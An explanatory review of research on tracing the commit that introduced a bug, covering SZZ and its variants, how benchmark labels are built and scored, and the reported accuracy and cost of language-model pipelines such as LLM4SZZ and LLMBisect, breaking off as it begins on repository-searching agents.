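# Can language models find the commit that introduced a bug? What the evidence shows

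## How the origin of a bug is traced, and how answers are scored

Programmers build most software through a long series of small changes, which they record in a version control system. Git is the most widely used of these systems, and a project's files together with their recorded history make up a Git repository. Each saved change is called a commit, and it may touch a single line or hundreds of files. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long string of digits and letters, and stores the author, the date, a pointer to the previous commit, and a commit message in which the author describes what the change does and ideally why. The diff of a commit shows the change itself, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added line. An edited line appears as one removal and one addition.

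A bug is a mistake in the code that makes a program misbehave. The commit that repairs it is the fix commit, and the earlier commit that introduced it is the bug-introducing commit, which many papers call the bug-inducing commit. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) defines the task as finding, given a fix commit, the set of earlier commits that each caused the bug or contributed to it. The set usually has one member, but a bug can also result from changes spread over several commits. Most studies start from the fix, though a few start before any fix exists. For nearly two decades researchers mainly used fixed rules for the task. Since about 2023 they have also used language models, systems like ChatGPT that have learned to read and write text and code from very large collections of both.

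The origin of a bug determines which releases of a program contain it, which matters most when the bug is a security hole. Many companies ship their own modified copies of Linux or Android and have to work out whether a flaw fixed in the original project is also in their copy. *LLMBisect* (2025), a paper on tracing bugs in the Linux kernel with language models, cites earlier findings that public vulnerability databases often list the affected versions incompletely or wrongly. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2019) observed that developers on open-source projects also often look for the introducing commit while they devise a fix. Researchers use introducing commits to train defect-prediction models, which flag risky new changes. The training data consist of old commits, each labelled by whether it introduced a bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 count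 in which 8 of 15 public defect-prediction datasets took their labels from the original version of a tracing method called SZZ, so models trained on those datasets also learn from its errors.

### SZZ, step by step

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) proposed the method, called SZZ after their initials, in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*. A fix removes or rewrites faulty lines, so the last change to those lines before the fix probably introduced the fault. In their example, a developer fixed bug 42233 in a Java file, Foo.java. They worked with CVS, a version control system that predates Git and numbers the successive revisions of each file.

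The fix turned revision 1.17 into revision 1.18. SZZ compares the two and finds that the fix changed or deleted lines 20, 40 and 60 of the old revision. It then runs the CVS command "annotate" on revision 1.17, the last one with the bug. For each line, the command shows the revision that last changed it, along with the developer and the date. Git's equivalent is git blame. Line 20, which divides a number by zero, was last changed in revision 1.11, from February 2003. Line 40 was last changed in revision 1.14, from May, and line 60 in revision 1.16, from June. These three revisions are the candidate set.

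SZZ then checks the dates. A user reported the bug on 3 April 2003, so the May and June revisions came too late to cause it. SZZ discards such late candidates unless they were attempted fixes or there is separate evidence that they introduced another bug. It keeps revision 1.11 because that revision predates the report.

The 2005 procedure also found the fixes itself, by matching numbers in commit messages to entries in a bug database. Later evaluations give the method a known fix commit, and many skip the date check because they lack the bug report's date. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) collected 1,930 fixes for *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, but only 212 had a usable bug report.

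### Where the tracing goes wrong

One of the motivating examples in *LLMBisect*, a bug in the kernel (the core of Linux), shows how the reasoning can fail even when the fix deletes exactly one line. A thermal zone is a part of a device whose temperature the kernel monitors. The function that registers a new zone keeps a pointer, tz, which holds the memory address of the zone's data. If registration fails, clean-up code runs from top to bottom. One line, "tz = NULL", makes the pointer point nowhere. A few lines later, another instruction tries to free a block of memory whose address it looks up through tz, and the look-up fails.

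The fix deletes "tz = NULL". Tracing that line leads to the commit that wrote it, which is the answer V-SZZ, a variant of SZZ for security bugs, returned. But the assignment was harmless when that commit was made, because nothing below it used tz. The failure became possible only when a later commit added the instruction that frees memory through tz. The fix doesn't change that instruction, so tracing the deleted line never leads to the later commit.

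Whether the later commit is the origin depends on the definition, and papers define it differently. *LLMBisect* counts the last commit that makes a bug triggerable. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instructs its system to ignore commits that only expose or trigger an existing bug and to report only the one that introduced the faulty logic. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026), a set of artificial Git histories for testing SZZ tools, requires every commit whose change is necessary for the failure. The thermal-zone failure needs both the assignment and the later look-up, so the *SZZBench* rule seems to require both commits. Under the *AGENTSZZ* rule, the answer depends on whether a harmless assignment already counts as a bug, which is debatable.

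A more ordinary trouble is that the last change to a line may have had nothing to do with its meaning. Someone re-indented it, or moved it, or merged a branch. Most of the rule-based variants try to filter out this noise:

- AG-SZZ, by Kim and colleagues, ignores blank lines, comments and formatting, and uses a graph of line histories to follow lines across revisions.
- DJ-SZZ, by Williams and Spacco, adds a Java-aware comparison that also skips non-executable changes such as import statements.
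- MA-SZZ, by da Costa and colleagues, skips merges, copies between branches and changes to file properties.
- RA-SZZ, by Neto and colleagues, skips refactorings, meaning restructurings that leave the program's behaviour alone; its detection tools work only on Java.
- L-SZZ and R-SZZ, by Davies and colleagues, cut the candidates down to one commit, L-SZZ to the largest and R-SZZ to the most recent.
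- V-SZZ follows a deleted line back to the earliest commit that touched it, on the theory that security holes tend to be old.
- TC-SZZ, from the 2023 kernel study by Lyu and colleagues, reports every commit in the line's history.

Two decades of work on the method have improved it less than one might expect. In the kernel study, the plain method found 58% of the commits that introduced bugs, and none of the five other implementations compared with it found more. TC-SZZ, which the study tested separately, does find more, but it also gives many wrong answers. R-SZZ found only 45%, but 59% of the commits it named were right, against 42% for the plain method.

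Filtering cannot help when no trail leads from the fix to the introducing commit. An add-only fix inserts lines and deletes none, so SZZ has nothing to trace; some papers call such a fix a ghost commit. One kernel fix, for example, only adds a forgotten check, in two new lines. In a cross-file case, the introducing commit and the fix changed different files. The kernel study describes a commit that changed a constant used by several files, so each of them needed a unit conversion. The commit left one of those files unchanged, and the fix later added the conversion there.

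Lyu and colleagues sorted the results of plain SZZ on 76,046 kernel fixes according to whether it found the introducing commits and, where it found none, why:

| Result of plain SZZ | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found every introducing commit | 43,846 | 57.66% |
| Found some of them | 1,002 | 1.32% |
| Found none: the fix only adds lines | 13,285 | 17.47% |
| Found none: the introducing commit only deleted lines | 361 | 0.47% |
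| Found none: origin further back in the history of the same lines | 3,115 | 4.10% |
| Found none: origin elsewhere in the history of the same function | 4,994 | 6.57% |
| Found none: origin elsewhere in the history of the same file | 3,965 | 5.21% |
| Found none: origin in a different file | 5,478 | 7.20% |

Add-only fixes and cross-file cases together make up almost a quarter of the total. The 7.20% figure excludes add-only fixes whose origin was also in another file. Of all introducing commits, more than 13% share no file with their fix. The kernel also seems unusually hard for SZZ. An earlier study of Apache projects, cited by the kernel study, found a median of 7.64% add-only fixes, and the share was 8.86% in the GitHub collection by Rosa and colleagues.

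Higo and colleagues confirmed the blind spot by running four SZZ tools in nine configurations on 279 small histories in which they had planted bugs. In the 14 histories where the fix only adds code, no configuration returned a commit. One configuration traced single tokens (words and symbols) instead of whole lines, which caused the same problem with other fixes. For example, a fix that turns "return locked;" into "return !locked;" replaces a line that ordinary blame can trace, but at the token level it only inserts an exclamation mark, leaving nothing to trace. Token-level tracing returned no commit in 63 histories, compared with 18 for the line-level version, although it passed slightly more histories overall.

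### Where the right answers come from

To score a method, researchers need bug fixes for which the commit that introduced the bug is already known. Using labels from SZZ would make the test circular, and outside researchers who label by hand may not know the code as well as the people who wrote it. *LLM4SZZ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines three datasets whose labels trace back to what developers wrote, keeping only C and Java projects. Several later papers reuse the combined dataset.

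| Collection | Source of the label | Fixes in the mixture | Introducing commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Fixes tags in kernel commit messages | 1,500 | 1,562 |
| GitHub | Fix messages that name the culprit | 361 | 362 |
| Apache | Bug reports and commit messages | 241 | 351 |

The Linux labels come from kernel developers. Since October 2013, they have added a line to many fix messages that starts with "Fixes:" and gives the hash of the introducing commit, followed by the first line of its message in parentheses. This Fixes tag goes through code review with the rest of the commit, and developers have written 11,000 to 13,000 tagged commits a year since 2019. In the 2023 study, Lyu and colleagues gathered the 76,046 tagged fixes up to November 2022. In a hand check of 383 of them, 81% of the labels were judged clearly right. Tang and colleagues drew their 1,500 at random from the 76,046.

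Other projects have no such convention, but their developers occasionally name the commit that introduced a bug. For example, one Apache Thrift commit message reads "THRIFT-4513: fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". Rosa and colleagues searched 19.6 million GitHub commits from 2011 to 2020 for messages like this, using grammatical rules that link a word for fixing and a word for a bug to a commit hash. Two people judged each of the 3,585 candidates and dropped any that either of them rejected. That left 1,930 fixes from 1,625 projects, an average of about 1.2 per project.

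The Apache collection comes from *Exploring and Exploiting the Correlations between Bug-Inducing and Bug-Fixing Commits*, by Wen and colleagues, which covers 333 bugs in seven large open-source projects. Risse and Böhme describe its labels as manually collected and verified. Tang and colleagues kept 241 fixes from five of the projects. These fixes have about 1.46 introducing commits each, against 1.04 in the Linux sample, so a method that names one commit per fix cannot reach full recall.

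All three collections favour bugs whose origin a developer had already worked out and written down, and they give no way to tell how typical such bugs are. In the Linux and GitHub collections, the fix message contains the answer, so a fair test has to redact the message, that is, delete the answer, before a model reads it.

### Scoring an answer

For each fix a method returns a set of commits, possibly empty, and the truth is also a set. Three numbers compare them:

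- precision = right commits named ÷ all commits named
- recall = right commits named ÷ all true commits
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose one commit introduced a bug, and SZZ names that commit and two others. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 1/3 × 1 ÷ (4/3), or 0.5. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number than the ordinary average, which is 0.67 here, so a method gains little by naming many extra commits.

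A real test has hundreds of fixes, and there are two common ways to combine their scores. Suppose the example had a second fix, for which SZZ names only the correct commit. Risse and Böhme calculate precision and recall for each fix, average each over all fixes, and compute F1 from the two averages. That gives a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. In the AGENTSZZ paper, Lyu and colleagues first add up the counts over all fixes. SZZ has named four commits, two of them correct, so precision is 0.5, recall is still 1 and F1 is 0.67. The two methods give F1 scores 0.13 apart for the same answers.

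Recall came out the same whether the commits were pooled across fixes or scores were averaged per fix, as it always will when every fix has exactly one true commit. Precision can differ, because pooling gives a fix with twenty named commits twenty times the weight of a fix with one. Rosa and colleagues saw this with a tool named SZZ Unleashed, whose precision was 0.09. Three fixes accounted for 72 of the commits it named, and three of those 72 were right. Leaving out the fixes with more than 20 named commits doubled the precision to 0.18.

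When a method names no commit, its precision is zero divided by zero. Pooling the counts across fixes avoids this, because an empty answer then lowers recall and leaves precision unchanged. Averaging per-fix scores requires a choice about how to count empty answers. Lyu and colleagues appear to have left them out of the average in the kernel study, since precision did not change when they removed the add-only fixes. Risse and Böhme seem to count their precision as zero, since R-SZZ, which names one commit or none, gets almost the same precision as recall in their results on all three collections whose fixes mostly have one true commit.

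Some tests give no partial credit. In 267 of the 279 histories of Higo and colleagues, an answer passes only if it contains every required commit and nothing else. SZZ Unleashed passed 156 histories when it traced each line one step back, but only 28 at its default setting of three steps, even though that setting had the highest recall of any configuration (0.771). In all 133 histories that it passed only at the shorter setting, the longer trace had found every required commit and some extra ones. A total score can also make a method look better than it is. A rule that always answers "the second commit" passed 160 histories and PyDriller, a standard SZZ tool, passed 161, but only 97 histories were common to both. Because the histories are artificial, none of these figures estimates accuracy on real projects.

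The choice of average affects published results on real projects. Three papers from 2026 report results for plain SZZ on the Java fixes in the GitHub collection. Risse and Böhme used 75 of these fixes, and *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) used 79.

| Paper | How it combines fixes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risse and Böhme | average per fix | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
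| Lyu and colleagues (AGENTSZZ) | pooled counts | 0.285 | 0.680 | 0.401 |
| Kondo and colleagues | pooled counts | 0.280 | 0.658 | 0.392 |

Recall barely changes while precision falls by two fifths, as expected when the method of averaging changes and each fix has one true commit. The raw counts that Kondo and colleagues report for their row are 52 right commits and 134 wrong ones, or about 2.4 named per fix. The choice of average affects SZZ's scores but hardly affects those of a method that names one commit per fix.

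The order of the methods also changes. With pooled counts on the GitHub Java fixes, Tang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.401 for plain SZZ, 0.500 for R-SZZ and 0.587 for their own method, which uses a language model. With per-fix averages, Risse and Böhme report 0.57, 0.47 and 0.55 for the same three, which moves plain SZZ from last to first. Scores from different papers therefore cannot go into one ranking, even when the papers name the same dataset. It is safe to compare only methods that one team ran on the same fixes and counted in the same way.

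## Accuracy tests of pipelines with fixed steps

The first language-model methods for this task kept the basic structure of SZZ. A program still collects candidate commits from the Git history, but the model makes some of the judgements that rules used to make, such as which lines of a fix relate to the bug. These methods are pipelines, meaning that their designers set the order of the steps beforehand and the model receives only the input each step provides. An early one, *CommitShield* (2025), works through the history of the files involved in a vulnerability, and its F1 was 15% to 27% higher than that of the SZZ methods it was compared with. Two later pipelines are described in enough detail to show where they gain and lose accuracy. LLM4SZZ, by Tang and colleagues, handles bugs of any kind in C and Java, while LLMBisect handles security vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

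### LLM4SZZ, step by step

Tang and colleagues designed LLM4SZZ around the mistakes of GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. For example, one fix in the Apache Accumulo database changes four files, and its commit message explains that the program had failed to check whether an instance name exists. When they gave the model the whole patch and asked for the faulty statements, it picked an annotation in a test file. When they gave it only the diff of the right file, it still picked a wrong line, because a diff shows just a few lines around each change. Once they showed it the complete function, it found the statement that reads the instance name, which was not in the diff. LLM4SZZ therefore tries to give the model less of the patch and more of the surrounding code.

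1. **Root cause and relevant files.** The model reads the diff and message of the fix, summarises the changes, states the root cause and names the files that bear on it. The program asks three times and shuffles the files each time, since models tend to overlook the middle of a long input. It keeps every file that appears in any of the three answers.
2. **A hint.** The program now shows the full text of each changed function, before and after the fix. The model lists the statements that cause the bug and those that repair it, with reasons. It may choose lines that the fix left alone, which makes add-only fixes traceable.
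3. **A test of understanding.** The program cuts out the code around the suspect statements twice, once from the version just before the fix and once from the fixed version. It shows the model each excerpt separately, together with the root cause and the hint. The model passes if it calls the first buggy and the second correct.
4. **If it passes, a choice among candidates.** Running git blame on the suspect statements gives the candidate set. The program goes through it from the newest commit to the oldest and asks whether the bug is present just after each commit and just before it. The first commit with the bug after and no bug before is the answer.
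5. **If it fails, a ranking.** The model picks suspect statements from the original diff and ranks them by relevance to the root cause. The program traces the top ones and returns the most recent commit it reaches. It also does this when step 4 finds no suitable commit.

A kernel bug illustrates the fourth step. A loop walks through a list while other threads may be changing it, and the fix puts a lock around the loop. The model names two suspect statements, the head of the loop and the line that prints each entry, and git blame traces them to two commits. The newer commit only changed what the program prints. The model finds the bug in the code both before and after that commit, so the search moves on to the older one. No earlier version of this code exists before the older commit, so the bug begins there.

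### What LLM4SZZ gained, and from which steps

Tang and colleagues tested the pipeline and the older methods on the combined Linux, GitHub and Apache fixes. Neural-SZZ, which appears in two rows below, is a neural network for Java trained on labelled fixes to rank deleted lines.

| Test set | Best earlier method | Its F1 | LLM4SZZ F1 | Relative gain | Recall, plain SZZ | Recall, LLM4SZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
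| Linux | plain SZZ and R-SZZ | 0.507 | 0.588 | 16.0% | 0.578 | 0.552 |
| GitHub, C | R-SZZ | 0.620 | 0.663 | 6.9% | 0.656 | 0.641 |
| GitHub, Java | Neural-SZZ | 0.520 | 0.587 | 12.9% | 0.680 | 0.569 |
| Apache | Neural-SZZ | 0.442 | 0.482 | 9.0% | 0.435 | 0.398 |

The relative gains of 6.9% to 16.0% amount to between four and eight points of F1 and come from higher precision. Plain SZZ still finds more of the introducing commits on all four sets, so the advantage depends on how heavily a score penalizes naming extra commits, as the per-fix averages of Risse and Böhme showed.

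On Linux, LLM4SZZ found 122 introducing commits that none of the older methods returned, 97 of them from fixes that only add lines. If the 1,500 sampled fixes resemble the full kernel collection, about 260 of them only add lines, so LLM4SZZ traced somewhat more than a third of those.

To see which steps mattered, Tang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The figures are F1 scores.

| Version | Linux | GitHub | Apache |
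|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.531 | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Ranking for every bug | 0.566 | 0.637 | 0.467 |
| Ranking for every bug, with whole functions shown | 0.534 | 0.598 | 0.463 |
| Choice among candidates for every bug | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.424 |
| The same, without the hint | 0.487 | 0.397 | 0.284 |
| Full pipeline | 0.588 | 0.647 | 0.482 |

In the direct version, the model states the root cause and picks the faulty statements, and every commit that git blame returns for those statements counts as an answer. On Linux, this version had the highest recall (0.609) and the lowest precision (0.470) of any version, much the same problem that plain SZZ has. Ranking narrows the answer to one commit per fix and raises precision to 0.621. A good part of the improvement over direct prompting thus comes from returning a single commit, which R-SZZ does by comparing dates, without a model.

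Ranking the candidates seems to contribute more than choosing among them, judging by the F1 scores in Tang and colleagues' tests, although they conclude the reverse. F1 falls by five to seven points without the ranking and by one to two points without the choice. The choice is more precise than the ranking (0.668 on Linux), but it returns nothing for many fixes, and recall drops to 0.450. The choice also depends heavily on the hint, which is the model's own notes on what to look for when it judges a version. Without the hint, F1 on the GitHub fixes falls from 0.579 to 0.397.

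The test of understanding sent 797 of the 2,102 fixes (38%) to the ranking. Tang and colleagues looked at 50 of these. In 32, the excerpt was still 330 to 1,887 lines long. In the other 18, the fix was subtle, such as swapping two statements or changing one word in a long string.

They also examined 50 wrong answers. In 27 of them, the introducing commit had changed another function or file, so tracing every line the model could see would not have led to it. In 11 the model chose the wrong statements, and in 12 it chose the wrong candidate. A better model in the same pipeline could not have avoided the first 27 errors, which may be why the choice of model made little difference. F1 scores with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Meta's freely downloadable model, stayed within about three points of those with GPT-4o-mini.

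For each fix, the method needs only 10 to 14 calls to the model, 14,500 to 24,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill text) and 20 to 30 seconds. Tang and colleagues did not use the larger GPT-4 because they estimated it would cost about $300 for one round of the experiment.

### Networks trained for the task

The idea for the ranking step comes from Neural-SZZ, the 2023 network in the results above. It turns each changed line into a list of numbers, links lines that depend on one another, and learns from labelled examples which deleted line most likely caused the bug. It works only on deleted lines in Java code. Its score on the Apache fixes may be too high, because the collection that supplied its training data includes the same 241 fixes.

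Later networks have improved on Neural-SZZ, though on a different measure, Recall@1, which is roughly the share of cases in which the deleted line ranked first is one that caused the bug. Neural-SZZ scores 0.779, and a network in *Identifying Root Cause of bugs by Capturing Changed Code Lines* (2025) scores 0.811. The network that Sun, Zhao and colleagues present in *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2025) scores 0.827. They train a simple classifier on part of the data and discard the examples whose labels contradict its confident predictions, assuming those labels are probably wrong. Then they train the network on the rest.

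These figures cannot be compared with the pipelines' F1 scores. The test has 675 Java fixes and leaves out every fix whose cause was not a deleted line, which removes the cases SZZ cannot handle. The remaining cases are fairly easy, since a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, scores 0.714. Neural-SZZ is the only network with results on both kinds of test. It scores 0.779 on this one, but its F1 scores for finding the commits themselves are 0.520 and 0.442.

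### LLMBisect, step by step

LLMBisect uses far more resources on each bug. Its test set has 200 kernel vulnerabilities from the public CVE catalogue, 100 each from 2023 and 2024, with labels from Fixes tags. *LLMBisect* reports that a hand check of these labels led to 11 corrections, and that the tags were removed before any model read the fix messages. The main model was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and built to reason at length before answering.

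The pipeline begins with three separate lists of candidates:

- **Patched functions.** This list holds every earlier commit that changed a function the fix changes. It is the longest.
- **Critical lines.** The model picks the lines that matter to the vulnerability, and the list holds the commits that changed those lines. If the fix only adds lines, the model looks for existing lines that use the same data. If the fix only moves lines, it also considers the statements they moved past. This list is 81% shorter on average than the first.
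- **Words in the fix message.** A program extracts names of functions, structures and variables from the message, as well as any commit hashes. It then searches the history of the files in the fix for commits that match.

A weakness of the third list is that deleting the Fixes tag leaves any hash that a developer mentions in the body of the commit message, and the program looks for such hashes. *LLMBisect* does not report how often one of them directly identified the commit that introduced the bug.

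Next the model looks at each commit on the lists separately, alongside the fix, and judges whether the commit introduced the vulnerability. For each list, it then considers the flagged commits together and picks the most likely one, which leaves at most three finalists. The model compares the finalists seven times, and the majority choice is the final answer.

One worked case is a crash in the kernel's driver for GSM modems. A clean-up function shuts down a connection and stops its timers, but a late status change could restart one of the timers after its memory had been freed. The fix adds a check to a different function and deletes nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace. The introducing commit, which added the timer, never touched the function that the fix changes. But the fix message mentions the clean-up function, which the introducing commit had edited. The three lists held 3, 2 and 35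 commits, and only the third included the introducing commit. After the model judged the commits one at a time, 1, 1 and 20 were left. The model picked the right commit from the 20, and all seven final votes went to it.

### Accuracy on the 200 kernel vulnerabilities

LLMBisect identified the right commit for 182 of the 200 vulnerabilities (91%), compared with 102 for V-SZZ and 66 for V0Finder. V0Finder takes the faulty function as it was just before the fix and treats older versions as vulnerable only if their text is the same, apart from trivial differences. Any real edit to the function therefore looks like the origin of the bug, and in 84 of its 134 errors V0Finder picked an edit unrelated to the vulnerability.

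The comparison is a little unfair to V-SZZ, which returns the earliest commit behind a deleted line, whereas the labels mark the last commit that made the bug triggerable. In 45 of V-SZZ's 98 errors, the introducing commit had modified the deleted lines but was not the first to write them. R-SZZ would have suited this definition better, but it scored only 45% in the large kernel study, so it probably would not have come close to 91% either.

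When the aim is to find the affected releases, a wrong commit matters less if it is close to the right one. LLMBisect had an F1 of 96.5% on this task and V-SZZ had 82.6%, a much smaller gap than in identifying the commit.

In ten of LLMBisect's 18 errors, the commit that introduced the bug was on none of the lists, so the model could not have chosen it. In eight of those ten, that commit and the fix had no file in common, and the search for the third list covers only the files in the fix. Git blame has the same problem with cross-file bugs. The other eight errors happened when the model compared commits, four within a list and four among the finalists.

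### One commit at a time, or side by side

The first and simplest version of the pipeline went through the commits that had changed the patched functions, from newest to oldest, as SZZ variants tend to do. It asked the model whether each commit had introduced the vulnerability and stopped at the first yes. With o1-preview, it was right in 61 of the 200 cases (30.5%). The same model later reached 91%.

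The second version used the same list and model. It judged every commit, then showed the model all the flagged commits and asked which was most likely to have introduced the bug. Accuracy rose to 77.5%.

Counts from the full pipeline explain the jump. The three lists together held about 6,450 wrong candidates. Judging them one at a time, the model cleared 4,839 and flagged more than 1,600, which is about one in four, or eight per bug. It also flagged all 190 true commits on the lists. A search that stops at the first flagged commit fails if the model flags any wrong candidate newer than the true commit. If there are four such candidates and the model clears each with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others, the search gets past all four with a probability of 0.75⁴, or 0.32.

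*LLMBisect* suggests that the model doesn't apply a clear definition of introducing a bug and flags any commit that looks related. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it asks whether the commit "introduced the vulnerability" without defining the phrase, although the labels follow a particular definition. No version of the experiment tested a prompt that included the definition.

LLM4SZZ's fourth step also goes through commits from newest to oldest and stops at the first hit, but the model is asked about the state of the code, and a commit counts as a hit only if the bug is present after it and absent before it. With a weaker model, this question gave high precision and many empty answers. The two studies used different models and bugs, so this is only a hint, but the trouble may come more from asking whether a change caused the bug than from looking at one commit at a time.

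The model was less accurate when it compared commits without first judging each one separately. Given as many of the most recent commits as fitted into its input, it picked the right one in 58% of cases. The true commit was missing from the list in 51 cases, and in 33 it was listed but the model chose another. Judging commits separately is a poor way to identify the true commit but a good way to narrow the list, since it removed three quarters of the wrong candidates and none of the right ones.

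| Version of LLMBisect (all with o1-preview) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patched functions, newest first, stop at the first yes | 30.5% |
| Patched functions, one choice from the most recent commits | 58% |
| Patched functions, judge all, then compare the flagged | 77.5% |
| Critical lines instead of patched functions | 81.5% |
| Patched functions and critical lines | 84% |
| Patched functions and message words | 83.5% |
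| Critical lines and message words | 85.5% |
| All three lists | 87% |
| All three lists and a vote of seven | 91% |

The lower half of the table deserves less trust than the upper half. With 200 bugs, half a percentage point is one bug, so 83.5%, 84% and 85.5% are practically the same result. Each list does cover cases that the others miss, and 15 of the 190 reachable commits appeared only on the list from the fix messages. (With all commit messages removed, accuracy falls to 71%.)

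The last step raised accuracy from 87% to 91%, a gain of eight bugs. The seven votes disagreed in only 23 of the 200 cases, mostly by six to one or five to two. The tallies imply that a single vote would have differed from the majority in about six cases on average. Voting can therefore account for at most about six of the eight bugs, and the rest is probably due to chance in a single run.

### Different models, and what they cost

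*LLMBisect* also reports results for the full pipeline with two other models. The pipeline got 91% right with o1-preview, 71% with Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and 65.5% with GPT-4o. Of GPT-4o's 69 errors, 49 came in the steps where the model compares several suspect commits. The weaker models fail at these comparisons, where the design puts the hard part of the work.

With o1-preview, the median cost per bug was $3.30 and the average was $4.90. Costs ranged from about $0.30 to about $41, and the most expensive bug used 2.8 million tokens. The average bug took 330,000 tokens, about 23 times what LLM4SZZ uses on a kernel fix. Most of the tokens are used to judge the long list of commits that changed the patched functions, and the seven rounds of voting use another large share.

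### How much belongs to the model

The 91% accuracy depended on both o1-preview and the scaffold of lists, filters and votes around it. With the simplest scaffold, o1-preview scored only 30.5%. GPT-4o, a weaker model, scored 65.5% with the full scaffold, about twice o1-preview's score with the simplest one. The 30.5% therefore doesn't show that o1-preview could not do the task, and there is no reason to expect 91% from every good model that is asked a plain question.

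*MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of models within one design. The design has three fixed stages, but it is partly agentic because the model may search the code within some of them. The model first works out the root cause from the vulnerability's public description and the fix, and a second call checks the reasoning. It then discards irrelevant parts of the fix and selects a suspect line. Finally, it traces that line back with git blame, one commit at a time, until the vulnerability is no longer there. Cao and colleagues removed hash references from the messages and tested eight models on three sets of vulnerabilities with human-checked labels. The table gives F1 scores for all eight models and, for comparison, three other methods.

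| Model or method | 100 C/C++ cases | 69 Java cases | 100 further Java cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
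| Plain SZZ | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| V-SZZ | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

On the C/C++ cases, the choice of model changes the score by up to 18 points, but the scaffold matters more. When Cao and colleagues replaced the walk back through history with a rule that takes the earliest commit behind the suspect line, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped from 0.74 to 0.48. The last three rows show that plain SZZ and V-SZZ score about as well as most of the models on the first two sets. The pipeline is clearly ahead only on the third set, where plain SZZ names many wrong commits.

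### The same pipelines on other projects

In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared LLM4SZZ and LLMBisect with their own method, D-SZZ, which uses no language model and traces the data that a security fix checks or corrects. They built a Linux set with labels from Fixes tags, as in *LLMBisect*, and labelled three other sets by hand: 557 recent fixes from 205 projects, 101 from tcpdump, which records network traffic, and 125 from the text editor Vim. They ran LLMBisect with GPT-5-mini because OpenAI no longer offered o1, and kept GPT-4o-mini for LLM4SZZ. The figures are F1 scores.

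| Method | Linux | 205 projects | tcpdump | Vim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SZZ | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| V-SZZ | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| LLMBisect | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| D-SZZ | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

LLMBisect still leads on Linux, with 66%, compared with 91% in the original test. It does much worse on other projects, and on Vim it gets fewer than half as many right as V-SZZ. Qi and colleagues attribute this to uninformative commit messages. Kernel developers explain their fixes at length, while the full message of one fix that LLMBisect got wrong is "Fixed #2581". Their explanation is plausible, and the paper *LLMBisect* predicts weaker results on projects with poorer messages.

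That can't be the whole explanation, because the Linux score also fell, even though the Linux messages in this test still contained the introducing commit's hash. A smaller model and a different sample may both have contributed to the Linux drop. On the three hand-labelled sets, the definition of the right answer also changed. Qi and colleagues label the earliest commit in which the vulnerability appears, which is closer to what V-SZZ looks for than to the last contributing commit that LLMBisect had to find.

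For LLM4SZZ, Qi and colleagues point to the ranking step, which the pipeline fell back on in 40% of cases. That share was already 38% in the original test, so it doesn't explain a drop in accuracy. Qi and colleagues also describe one Vim example in which the pipeline lost the true commit during tracing. That problem fits better with the errors that Tang and colleagues had already found.

Newer models have superseded GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and o1-preview, which all date from 2024. The main results for both pipelines therefore apply to old models in particular scaffolds, and nobody can reproduce the 91% exactly because o1 has been withdrawn. In 2026, Risse and Böhme built an agent that beat all previous approaches, including pipelines with fixed steps, by at least nine F1 points on four datasets.

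## Accuracy tests of agents that search the repository

The pipelines failed on many bugs because the introducing commit was not among the candidates the model could choose from. An agent can look for more candidates. It is a language model that runs a text search or a Git command, reads the output and decides what to run next, until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. Four teams published tests of such agents in 2026. The tests differ mainly in how much of the history the agent can access and how much advice it gets on where to look.

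Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSZZ*, first measured how much a wider search could add. They took the 2,102 Linux, GitHub and Apache fixes that Tang and colleagues had used to test LLM4SZZ, ran git blame on the lines each fix deleted or rewrote, and checked where the commit that introduced the bug stood relative to the commits git blame returned.

| Position of the introducing commit | Share of 2,272 commits |
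|---|---|
| Among the commits that git blame names | 57.2% |
| Older than those commits | 10.3% |
| Between those commits and the fix | 17.7% |
| The fix only adds lines, so there is nothing to blame | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.7% |

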